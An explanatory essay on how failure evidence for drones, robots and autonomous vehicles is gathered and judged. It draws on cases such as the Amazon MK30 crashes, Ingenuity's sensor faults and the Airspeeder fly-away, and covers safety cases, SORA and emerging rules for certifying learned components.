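In the early 2000s the roboticist Jennifer Carlson collected failure records from unmanned ground vehicles in the field. *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean, 2012) summarises her results, which cover 24 robots of 15 models, from a 3.6-kilogram crawler to a tank of more than 27 tons. The robots' missions included searching the World Trade Center ruins and clearing mines in Bosnia.

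The robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. Those made by Inuktun averaged 6.1 hours, which gives a 72% chance of completing a two-hour mission without a failure. Robots made by iRobot failed about as often but were ready for use only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for Inuktun's. These figures imply an average repair time of about 40 minutes for an Inuktun robot and 11 hours for an iRobot one. The army's robots had only 1.16 failures a day, but 95% of them ended the mission.

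The parts that move the robot failed most often. Dirt collected in gears, and tracks came off the wheels. Many sensor problems came from the surroundings, such as mud on a lens or poor light, while the sensor itself still worked. Control-system failures left robots unresponsive or moving uncontrollably, and the usual remedy was to restart them.

Failure counts depend heavily on how closely someone watches the robots. At the World Trade Center, where the records were detailed, Carlson found 1.4 minor failures a minute, about 500 times the rate of one failure every 6.1 hours. The robots are more than twenty years old, so these rates are a poor guide to current machines. Causes such as mud in the gears may have changed less.

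### Estimating losses that did not happen

Operators lose so few underwater vehicles that counting losses gives little information about the risk of losing one. Britain lost Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. Before its successor, Autosub3, went under the Pine Island Glacier in 2009, the researchers Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor gave a panel of experts 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history. The experts estimated how likely each one was to cause a loss in different settings, including open water and under an ice shelf.

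This method treats each fault as a fraction of a loss. Suppose 20 recorded missions reached the distance at which a fault occurred, and the experts judge that the fault would have a 20% chance of causing the loss of the vehicle under ice. The estimated probability of surviving beyond that distance then falls by 0.2 ÷ 20, or 1%. In open water, where the vehicle can surface and wait for its ship, the experts might put the chance of loss at 2%, and the estimate would fall by only 0.1%.

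The method uses the whole fault history instead of one or two losses, but its accuracy depends on the experts' judgment. Autosub3 returned from all six missions under the glacier that year. However, six successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of up to 39% per mission, so they provide little evidence of whether the estimate is accurate.

### Drone accidents without flight hours

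Counts of drone accidents usually come without the number of flights or flight hours needed to calculate rates. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) report on a 2019 crash, includes several such counts. In one of the AAIB's 2020 bulletins, five of seven drone investigations involved a loss of control that led to a crash or a fly-away, in which the aircraft leaves its planned area. Another report listed 16 losses of control with a single type of drone in 20 months, but without flight hours, this count doesn't show whether that type was more prone to loss of control than others or was just flown more.

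The report also cites research by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which found that 26% of drone owners had lost a drone. About half of the missing drones disappeared because of battery loss, poor signal or a technology failure, and about a quarter because of pilot error. If these shares applied to the 106,000 operators registered in Britain in 2020, around 14,000 would have lost a drone to a technical problem. Investigators examined only a tiny fraction of that number of cases.

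The cases that reach investigators tend to involve large aircraft, injuries, property damage or an operator with a legal duty to report, so they are not a random sample. In November 2025, an Amazon delivery drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and then landed safely. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) classified this as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. A fallback that works is therefore less likely to appear in the accident record than one that fails.

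Operators' own reports can also be wrong. After the Airspeeder crash, the operator reported that its crew had not used the kill switch because the aircraft was above the crowd. In fact, the crew had tried the switch and it had not worked. An analyst who relied on the operator's report would have misclassified the crash.

### How many clean hours are enough

Suppose a fleet has flown n hours without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so at 95% confidence

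failure rate ≤ 3 ÷ n

Showing that a drone fails no more than once per million hours takes about three million flight hours without a failure. A hundred drones that each fly eight hours a day would need just over ten years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, and after two failures it rises to about 6.3 million.

Few operators have records of this length. FLYING reports that the drone companies Zipline and Wing had together completed more than 2 million deliveries by late 2025. If each took ten minutes, that is about 330,000 flight hours. Even if no drone had crashed, this combined record of two different designs would support only an upper limit of nine crashes per million hours. Amazon's drone service passed 100 deliveries in 2023, but according to FLYING, Amazon had not updated the figure since, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its drones.

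A software update can restart the count of service hours, because the drones flew the earlier hours with a different program. If the hundred-drone fleet received a major update every month, each version would accumulate about 24,000 hours, which supports a limit of roughly 120 failures per million hours. Restarting the count is probably right if an update changes how the drone measures height, but too strict if it only changes the colour of a status light. For updates between those extremes, engineers need to justify counting the old hours.

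Flight conditions matter in the same way. If 2% of three million failure-free hours were flown in rain, only 60,000 hours are evidence about rainy flight, and the upper bound on the failure rate in rain is 50 per million hours. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, since drones in a fleet run the same software and can fail for the same reason at around the same time.

### Propellers that stopped 66 metres up

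On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30, a delivery drone with six propellers, dropped a package at the company's test range in Oregon and returned to its landing pad. At a height of 66 metres, it cut power to all its propellers and fell, leaving less than four seconds before impact. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 56 metres. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal (2025), reports that faulty readings from the lidar, which measures the drone's height above the ground, made the software treat the drones as landed, when stopping the propellers would have been correct.

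The NTSB gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Accounts differ on the role of rain. According to Bloomberg, the drones were flying in light rain, and NTSB documents state that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. DroneDJ (2025) similarly describes a change that made the lidar more sensitive. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. If the fault also occurs in dry air, grounding the drones in wet weather would not prevent it.

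Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs under its body that the ground pushed in on landing. Its software confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three landing sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. The company calls it irresponsible to assume that they would have prevented the accident, and says it has found ways to replicate them. Prongs can jam, and mud could jam both at once, but the drone would cut its power in the air only if both prongs jammed, or if one jammed while the lidar gave a false reading.

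If the software wrongly treats a flying drone as landed, the drone is destroyed and anyone below is in danger. The opposite error only keeps the propellers turning a little longer on the pad. Suppose the first error is 10,000 times as bad as running the propellers for another second. The software should then wait that second unless it is more than 99.99% certain that the drone has landed. A barometer or satellite receiver is too imprecise to detect the exact moment of touchdown, but either could easily reveal an error of 66 metres.

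Amazon stopped its commercial flights in January 2025 to change the software. At the time, a spokesperson told DroneDJ that "the overall architecture of the drone has performed as expected". Amazon also said dust at its site near Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, cause inaccurate altitude data. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March, and deliveries resumed in April. According to Amazon, the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, though it declined to explain how.

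### Two sensor problems on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Radio signals take minutes to reach the planet, so no operator could step in during a flight. The helicopter's inertial measurement unit tracked its motion, and a downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second to correct the accumulating errors. For each picture, the software predicted where features on the ground should appear when it was taken, then used the difference between the prediction and the picture to correct the helicopter's estimated position, speed and tilt.

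About 54 seconds into the Ingenuity Mars helicopter's sixth flight, in May 2021, one picture was lost between the camera and the software. One lost picture would have had little effect by itself, but NASA explains that every later picture then arrived with the wrong timestamp. If the timestamps were off by the interval between pictures, a thirtieth of a second, a helicopter moving at 4 metres per second would be 13 centimetres from where the software expected it. The software treated this difference as an error in its own estimate and corrected it, and the next picture produced another false error. The helicopter began to swing back and forth, tilting by up to 20 degrees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely*.

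It still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. NASA credits two design decisions. Engineers had given the controller enough stability margin to tolerate sizeable errors, including timing errors, and had designed the software to stop using camera images during the last part of the descent. The software never diagnosed the fault, so this was passive fault tolerance, followed by a planned switch that happened to remove the faulty input.

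In 2022 the inclinometer failed on Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter. This sensor measured the direction of gravity before take-off, which gave the software the helicopter's starting tilt. The accelerometers could also measure this while the helicopter stood still, though less accurately. NASA's engineers had prepared for this failure before the helicopter reached Mars. They sent a software patch that replaced the failed sensor's data with values calculated from the accelerometers, and Ingenuity flew again that June.

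Analytical redundancy successfully replaced Ingenuity's failed inclinometer, but the conditions were favorable. The sensor failed while the helicopter was on the ground, engineers could study the problem for weeks, and the substitute was needed only before take-off. Ingenuity's last flight, in January 2024, had none of these advantages. The camera was probably working normally, but NASA's investigators think the smooth sand most likely had too few visible features for the navigation software to estimate the helicopter's speed accurately. The helicopter landed while moving sideways too fast, and the impact broke its rotor blades.

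### A kill switch that nobody knew was dead

The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95-kilogram quadrotor, a scale model of a planned racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019 a pilot on the ground flew it by radio in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. After 65 seconds, as it turned and climbed, the aircraft stopped responding. Its software had lost the radio link, so it automatically levelled the aircraft and held the throttle at the last commanded setting, which was high enough to keep it climbing.

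The crew then used the kill switch, which should have cut power to the flight controller and stopped the motors, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, hitting the ground with 24,800 joules of energy. The AAIB notes that a 5-kilogram object falling 3 metres, with about 140 joules, could kill a person. An MK30 weighing 35 kilograms would have nearly 23,000 joules after a fall from 66 metres, ignoring air drag.

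The AAIB could not establish exactly why the link or the kill switch failed, because the aircraft carried no flight recorder. There were several possible causes. The control box holding both systems had come from another Airspeeder, which had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected its circuits since. The boards failed every class of the workmanship standard that the investigators applied. The radio transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, although all earlier flights in Australia had used 1 watt. After its own investigation, the operator blamed a frequency conflict.

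The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so a failure of the main link alone should not have disabled it. However, both systems were in the same box, so they were exposed to the same vibration and shared a service history. The kill switch worked in a test before take-off, but it had no way to report back to the ground, so it could have failed at any time after that without anyone noticing. The crew had surveyed the site for radio blind spots using the main control link but not the kill switch.

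The failure could stay hidden because an electrical relay supplied power to the flight controller unless the kill switch opened it, so the aircraft flew normally even with a dead kill switch. The designers chose this wiring so that a fault in the switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. With the opposite wiring, a dead kill switch would have cut the power at once and dropped the aircraft, probably inside the area kept clear of people. The AAIB considers that risk more acceptable for such a large aircraft near a crowd. It also considers that automatically cutting the power as soon as the link failed would have been safer than waiting for the crew to do it.

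An automatic cut-off would have needed a carefully chosen delay. Acting on every brief interruption would have destroyed aircraft needlessly, but each second of delay at the permitted speed of 11 metres per second adds 11 metres to the distance travelled. The AAIB calculated that the crew had at most 2.1 seconds to keep a falling aircraft within the safety buffer. The pilot also flew at up to 25 metres per second. At that speed, the aircraft would have crossed the whole 45-metre buffer even if the power had gone off immediately.

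In its safety assessment, the operator had rated a radio link failure as catastrophic but improbable and listed the kill switch as one of the remedies. The assessment did not cover the case where the kill switch also failed. After the crash, the operator introduced a formal safety management system. The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including automatic safety systems and data recorders for comparable aircraft.

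### A robotaxi that pulled over after a collision

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Pulling over was a fallback meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic can be safer than blocking a lane. The taxi's software had classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had hit the pedestrian with its front and she was now underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. The camera was working, but the software did not detect from its images that a person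 was under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind. The update prevents the movement that did the additional harm, but it also means the cars will block the road more often. In its recall report, the company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a test programme would have to cover 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. Engineers are more likely to find such a flaw by asking what each fallback would do if the software had misjudged the situation.

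### Wrong conclusions and ordinary breakage

In the MK30, the robotaxi and Ingenuity's sixth flight, the motors and wheels did what the software commanded, but the commands were based on wrong information. The MK30's software had the wrong height, the robotaxi's had the wrong type of collision, and Ingenuity's had the wrong time. A controller that tolerates the loss of a rotor would not have helped. The Airspeeder only partly fits this pattern, because its software seems to have detected the lost link correctly. Its fallback relied on the last throttle setting still being safe, and its crew assumed the kill switch still worked.

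A fallback can also cause a crash when the software has detected the danger correctly. In February 2025 Amazon tested the MK30's "safe contingent landing", its emergency descent to a clear spot. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as it should, but struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The operator found no mechanical failure.

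These cases attract attention because they are strange, and other American accidents and incidents from the same period look more ordinary.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Amazon MK27-2 | Lost power because of an undercharged battery |
| September 2024 | Two Amazon MK30s | Collided during a test of engine failure; operator error |
| December 2024 | Two Amazon MK30s | Stopped their propellers in the air |
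| December 2024 | MQ-9A Reaper | Crashed into the Mediterranean after a coupling failed |
| December 2024 | Light-show drones | Several lost control over Orlando; a child was seriously injured |
| February 2025 | Amazon MK30 | Hit a cart during an emergency descent |
| April 2025 | V-BAT | Lost engine power after a throttle servo malfunctioned |
| August 2025 | VA 001 | Lost engine power near the end of a 72-hour flight |
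| October 2025 | Two Amazon MK30s | Hit the same crane within minutes |
| November 2025 | Amazon MK30 | Clipped a cable, then landed safely |

Four of these ten events began with a loss of power or a mechanical failure. The Aviation Safety Network's database records the undercharged battery, and Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ABBREVIATED ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2025) covers the Reaper, a military aircraft worth $13.1 million. The servo failure appears in Adam Report's *Loss of engine power (total)* (2025), a blog's copy of an NTSB report. The NTSB (2025) reports that the VA 001 was less than an hour from home when its engine stopped, and the agency had not yet determined the cause. These failures are more like Carlson's than like a false landing signal.

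Three other events involved obstacles. In Arizona, a drone hit a crane, and a second drone hit the same crane while the operator was still investigating the first impact. The NTSB (2025) traced the second drone to a point about 50 metres east of the crane. It was heading east and had dropped from about 60 metres to 18 metres in its last four seconds of contact. This is consistent with a drone already falling after the impact, although the order of events is unclear, according to FLYING. Although a crane is not a vehicle fault, a perception system that misses one leaves the software with a false picture of its surroundings, much as a faulty lidar does.

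The ten events are a convenience sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of accidents any cause accounts for. Six of them involve Amazon, partly because journalists follow its drones closely. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the only serious injury among the ten, which was caused by small drones in the Orlando show, so an aircraft's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Daleo, a reporter for FLYING, describes another MK30 crashing into a Texas apartment building within three months of the cable incident.

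Crestani and colleagues question whether the faults that researchers learn to detect are the ones most likely to occur. The comparison with flight tests gives this doubt some support, since most of those tests stopped a single rotor, yet none of the ten events is recorded as a crash caused by one stopped rotor. Such failures may be rare. Alternatively, fault tolerance may usually let drones with six or eight rotors survive them and land, so nobody opens an investigation, as with the cable in Waco.

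## How regulators and standards combine the evidence

An aviation authority deciding whether a delivery drone may fly over a town has to weigh proofs, simulations, a few flight tests and perhaps a short service record. None is enough alone. The usual way to combine them is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicant divides the main claim into smaller ones until a proof, a test or a record can support each one.

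### A safety case for a lost rotor

A hypothetical 5-kilogram hexacopter with a parachute delivers parcels over a suburb from 60 metres. The claim is that losing a rotor will not seriously injure anyone on the ground.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability: the drone can stay level and control its descent on five rotors | Proof, with measured mass and thrust | Lower thrust from a nearly empty battery |
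| Detection: the software finds the failure in time | Injected faults in simulation and flight, false-alarm records | Kinds of failure that nobody injected |
| Landing: the drone comes down away from people | Flight tests in wind, tests of the software that looks for people | A person whom the software misses |
| Containment: the drone stays inside its approved area | Fault analysis, tests of the emergency cut-off | A part that the autopilot and the cut-off share |
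| Parachute: if recovery fails, the parachute slows the fall enough | Repeated deployments, injury measurements | Too little height, or a trigger that never fires |

The controllability proof is the strongest part of the evidence, but it depends on accurate figures for rotor lift. With the usual method of dividing lift among the rotors, a standard hexacopter that gives up control of its heading needs each rotor to be able to lift more than 5/18 of the vehicle's weight, which is 13.6 newtons here. Rotors that can each lift 15 newtons on a full battery but only 13 on a nearly empty one meet this condition at take-off but not near the end of the flight.

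Well-supported sub-claims can also leave gaps between them. The proof applies to a drone near hover, and a test of the detector may end when the alarm goes off. If the drone has tilted by 40 degrees by then, neither covers what happens next. The applicant therefore also needs tests that run from the moment of failure to a steady descent.

The parachute adds much less protection if it relies on the drone's failure-detection software to trigger it. Suppose the drone loses a rotor once in 2,000 flight hours, recovery fails in 5% of these cases, and the parachute fails in 5% of deployments. (Sixty successful deployments out of 60 would support the parachute figure at 95% confidence.) If the recovery and parachute failures are independent, the drone falls uncontrolled about once in 800,000 hours. But if four fifths of the failed recoveries happen because the software missed the rotor failure,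 and the parachute waits for the same software, uncontrolled falls become about 16 times as frequent, or one in roughly 49,000 hours. A separate trigger that senses free fall or extreme tilt would restore most of the benefit.

A slowed fall can still injure someone, because at 4 metres per second the drone carries 40 joules. US rules for flying small drones over people limit injury to what a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) in one category and 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) in another. A bending frame or a glancing blow transfers less than the full 40 joules, so the applicant would have to measure the transfer in impact tests. Both categories also forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin, so the parachute system must stop the remaining propellers.

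### A safer vehicle or a safer place to fly

Regulators can require the vehicle itself to have a low probability of failure, as they do for large airliners. The limits for airliners are about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per 10 million hours and one major failure per 100,000 hours. Since nobody can measure such rates for software, developers follow stricter procedures when the consequences of an error would be worse. Level A, the strictest, applies to software whose errors could be catastrophic, level B to software whose errors could cause hazardous conditions, level C to major ones and level D to minor ones.

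Regulators can instead limit harm by restricting where the vehicle operates. The best-known method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common recommendations for drones. SORA aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. It assigns each operation a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. This class and the risk of meeting other aircraft determine which of six assurance levels applies, and each level corresponds to a tolerable rate of losing control from any cause.

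The table shows version 2.5, from 2024, for a drone up to 1 metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second, in airspace where it is very unlikely to meet another aircraft.

| Ground below | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Tolerable losses of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area without bystanders | 1 | I | 1 in 10 hours |
| Under 50 people per km² | 3 | II | 1 in 100 hours |
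| Under 500 people per km² | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Under 5,000 people per km² | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Under 50,000 people per km² | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours |

The delivery drone could therefore be permitted over farmland and refused over the suburb with the same rotors. A parachute lowers the class by one if the evidence for it is adequate, or by two if the evidence is very strong. Over the suburb, lowering the class by one reduces the assurance level from IV to III. If the operator had to support the tolerable rate from service hours alone, it would then need 3,000 hours without a loss of control instead of 30,000. SORA usually requires the operator to meet a list of safety objectives instead, with increasing levels of rigour. The operator's own declaration is enough for the least demanding level, while the most demanding requires a competent third party to check the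 evidence.

Operating limits protect people only if the drone stays inside them. The 2019 version of SORA therefore had a stricter containment rule for drones flying near crowds or other sensitive areas. The probability of leaving the planned volume had to be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure was allowed to take the drone beyond the buffer around that volume. Such a rule should exclude designs like the Airspeeder, whose radio link and kill switch shared one box.

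Population figures are also averages, so they can miss brief changes, such as a school playground filling and emptying within minutes. Carrying passengers limits this strategy more severely, because empty ground below doesn't protect the people aboard, so an air taxi itself has to be reliable. For small drones, though, restricting the operation seems more defensible, since an operator can collect evidence for a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours but not for one in a billion hours.

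### What applies in December 2026

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations currently governs most commercial drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that an operator needs an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's view. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general framework for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. DLA Piper (2025) describes it as performance-based, meaning it sets outcomes more than designs, and notes that it does not allow drones to carry people. The proposal relies heavily on operating limits. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, flights would have to stay at or below 400 feet, start from access-controlled sites and keep within FAA-approved boundaries.

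Part 108 is still not final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the final text since 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA then missed the 7 December deadline that followed from an act of Congress. It had already missed a February deadline set by President Trump. DroneXL (2026) attributes the earlier delay to a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft must give way, which is unrelated to component failure.

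The EU's drone rules, Regulation 2019/947, have applied since the end of 2020 and divide operations into three categories. Low-risk flights with a drone under 25 kilograms, within sight and below 120 metres, need no prior authorisation. Riskier flights are in the "specific" category, where an operator normally needs authorisation based on a risk assessment. SORA is an accepted method for that assessment. Flights that carry people are in the "certified" category, which has requirements much closer to those for crewed aircraft.

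The rules for learned components are less settled. In November 2025 the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, to match the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Bailey (2025) reported that a further proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each field of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

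Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The two bodies' slide presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

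The standards body ASTM International published F3269, the standard for runtime assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor can override an unverified controller. The standard is voluntary, and an applicant can rely on it only as far as the authority accepts it.

For road vehicles, SAE's standard J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour needs about 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop, and its brakes, steering and sensors must work well enough during that time to keep it in its lane. The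 Cruise robotaxi case showed that the right manoeuvre also depends on what has just happened. According to a 2025 presentation by the consultancy exida, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, sets requirements for AI in road vehicles, whereas an earlier ISO report only summarised risks and techniques.

The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships uses the term "fallback state" for a pre-planned state that a ship can enter when it can no longer operate within its intended limits. Stopping may not be enough, because a ship without power drifts. In open water the fallback might be to hold position or drift slowly, while in a narrow channel it might be to anchor or hand over to a remote crew. The organisation's 2025 timetable scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. Ship classification societies, which check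 vessels against technical rules, have their own guidance. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers a learned system's life cycle, the responsibilities of its providers and deployers, and data collection.

### What a learned component has to show

Conventional software certification relies on tracing every line of code back to a written requirement. A neural network's weights come from data, so they can't be traced this way. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the problem as systems gaining their abilities through learning instead of design, without the engineering principles that normally guide design.

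*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives a good example of how older test methods become uninformative when applied to neural networks. Testers of critical software measure how much of the code their tests have run. A neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

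EASA requires "learning assurance", planned activities to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the trained model generalises beyond its training data. The FAA wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product.

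| | Limits on use | Data | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | No level A or B functions at first; a declared operating domain | Complete, accurate, representative and traceable to each version of the model | Data recording and monitoring |
| FAA's approach | Less critical functions first | Must cover the valid range of inputs | Initial approvals only for models that no longer change |
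| Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 | Up to level C | Separate sets for training, validation and testing | No learning |
| ASTM F3269 | A trusted monitor must be able to override the function | No specific requirement | Continuous monitoring during operation |

For a network that detects lost rotors, the operating domain would have to include the first tenths of a second after a failure, at all permitted speeds, tilts and payloads. Ten thousand hours of healthy flight would add little to that part of the data, so the applicant would need data from deliberate failures or from a simulator shown to be accurate. If the only failures in the data are motors stopped by software, a broken blade lies outside the domain, and an honest applicant would have to declare this.

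The ban on learning in service excludes several controllers that have handled faults in experiments, including those on O'Connell and colleagues' octocopter and in Taheri and colleagues' simulated spacecraft. The draft standard also covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. This excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning, such as those in *MAVEN*, even when their weights stay fixed in flight. EUROCAE lists a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

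EASA has gone further, but only in guidance, which does not authorize flight. The third issue of its concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

### Certifying the network or the guarded system

Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, provides the one working example of approval for a network by itself. The company replaced a computation-heavy algorithm with a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. It documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would meet the existing requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only one part of a larger program. But the network performs a level D function,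 and a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. The case shows that such documentation can meet the existing requirements, but it provides little evidence about a network that has to save a drone within 0.2 seconds.

Supporters of the guarded system argue that nobody needs to certify such a network if a verified monitor and backup perform the critical function. The ASTM standard takes this approach, which could even accommodate a controller that keeps learning. The approach also offers a way around the exclusion of levels A and B, because aviation practice allows a lower level for a function if an independent part of the system protects against its errors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. The two positions seem compatible only if the applicant can show that the protection is independent.

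That is difficult on a damaged vehicle, where the monitor and network may depend on the same frozen sensor, and the backup may need the rotor that has stopped. Some outputs also have no simple check. A monitor can compare a drone's tilt with a limit, but to check whether a landing spot is free of people, it would have to recognise people, which is the learned component's task. The guarded system therefore looks like the better option for controllers, while perception will probably need direct evidence about the network as well. In the safety case for the lost rotor, the landing sub-claim would probably need this direct evidence. An operator who cannot supply it could avoid the need for it by flying only above ground that is closed to the public.

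### Late rules and convenient arguments

Prescriptive rules, which specify methods in detail, lag behind the technology. Congress wanted a proposal for flights beyond the pilot's view by September 2024. The FAA published it eleven months late, and the final rule has missed two more deadlines. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has worked for seven years on a standard, and its first issue will exclude the kind of training used for many fault-tolerant drone controllers.

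Some of this caution is justified. No existing method can verify a reinforcement-learned policy for a quadrotor that has just lost a propeller, so a detailed rule written now might make the wrong test a legal requirement. Authorities can also approve single projects in the meantime, through "issue papers" in the United States and "special conditions" in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, argue that these case-by-case approvals could make companies certify the same product twice, and that the cost might keep useful systems off the market. Performance-based rules are a partial remedy because they leave the method open, but someone still has to decide what evidence is adequate.

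Safety cases adapt more easily to new methods, but their weakness is that the applicant writing one has already built the drone and looks for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The Airspeeder operator's safety assessment similarly omitted the possibility of the kill switch failing.

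Omissions are hard to spot because the argument looks complete without the missing claims. The hexacopter's safety case also has an omission, since none of its five sub-claims covers a propeller that comes off in flight and itself falls on the suburb.

Defenders of safety cases answer that critics can at least challenge a written argument, whereas a completed checklist can hide the same assumption. They also propose safeguards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires independent assessment of the safety case and measurements during operation to test its claims. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how they will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

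An applicant can also state in advance what evidence would prove the safety case wrong. The case for the hexacopter with a separate parachute trigger predicts one uncontrolled fall in about 800,000 hours. If that rate were correct, the chance of two or more falls in the first 50,000 hours would be about 1 in 500. The operator could agree before the first delivery that two uncontrolled falls within those hours will end the permission, whatever explanation the investigation finds.
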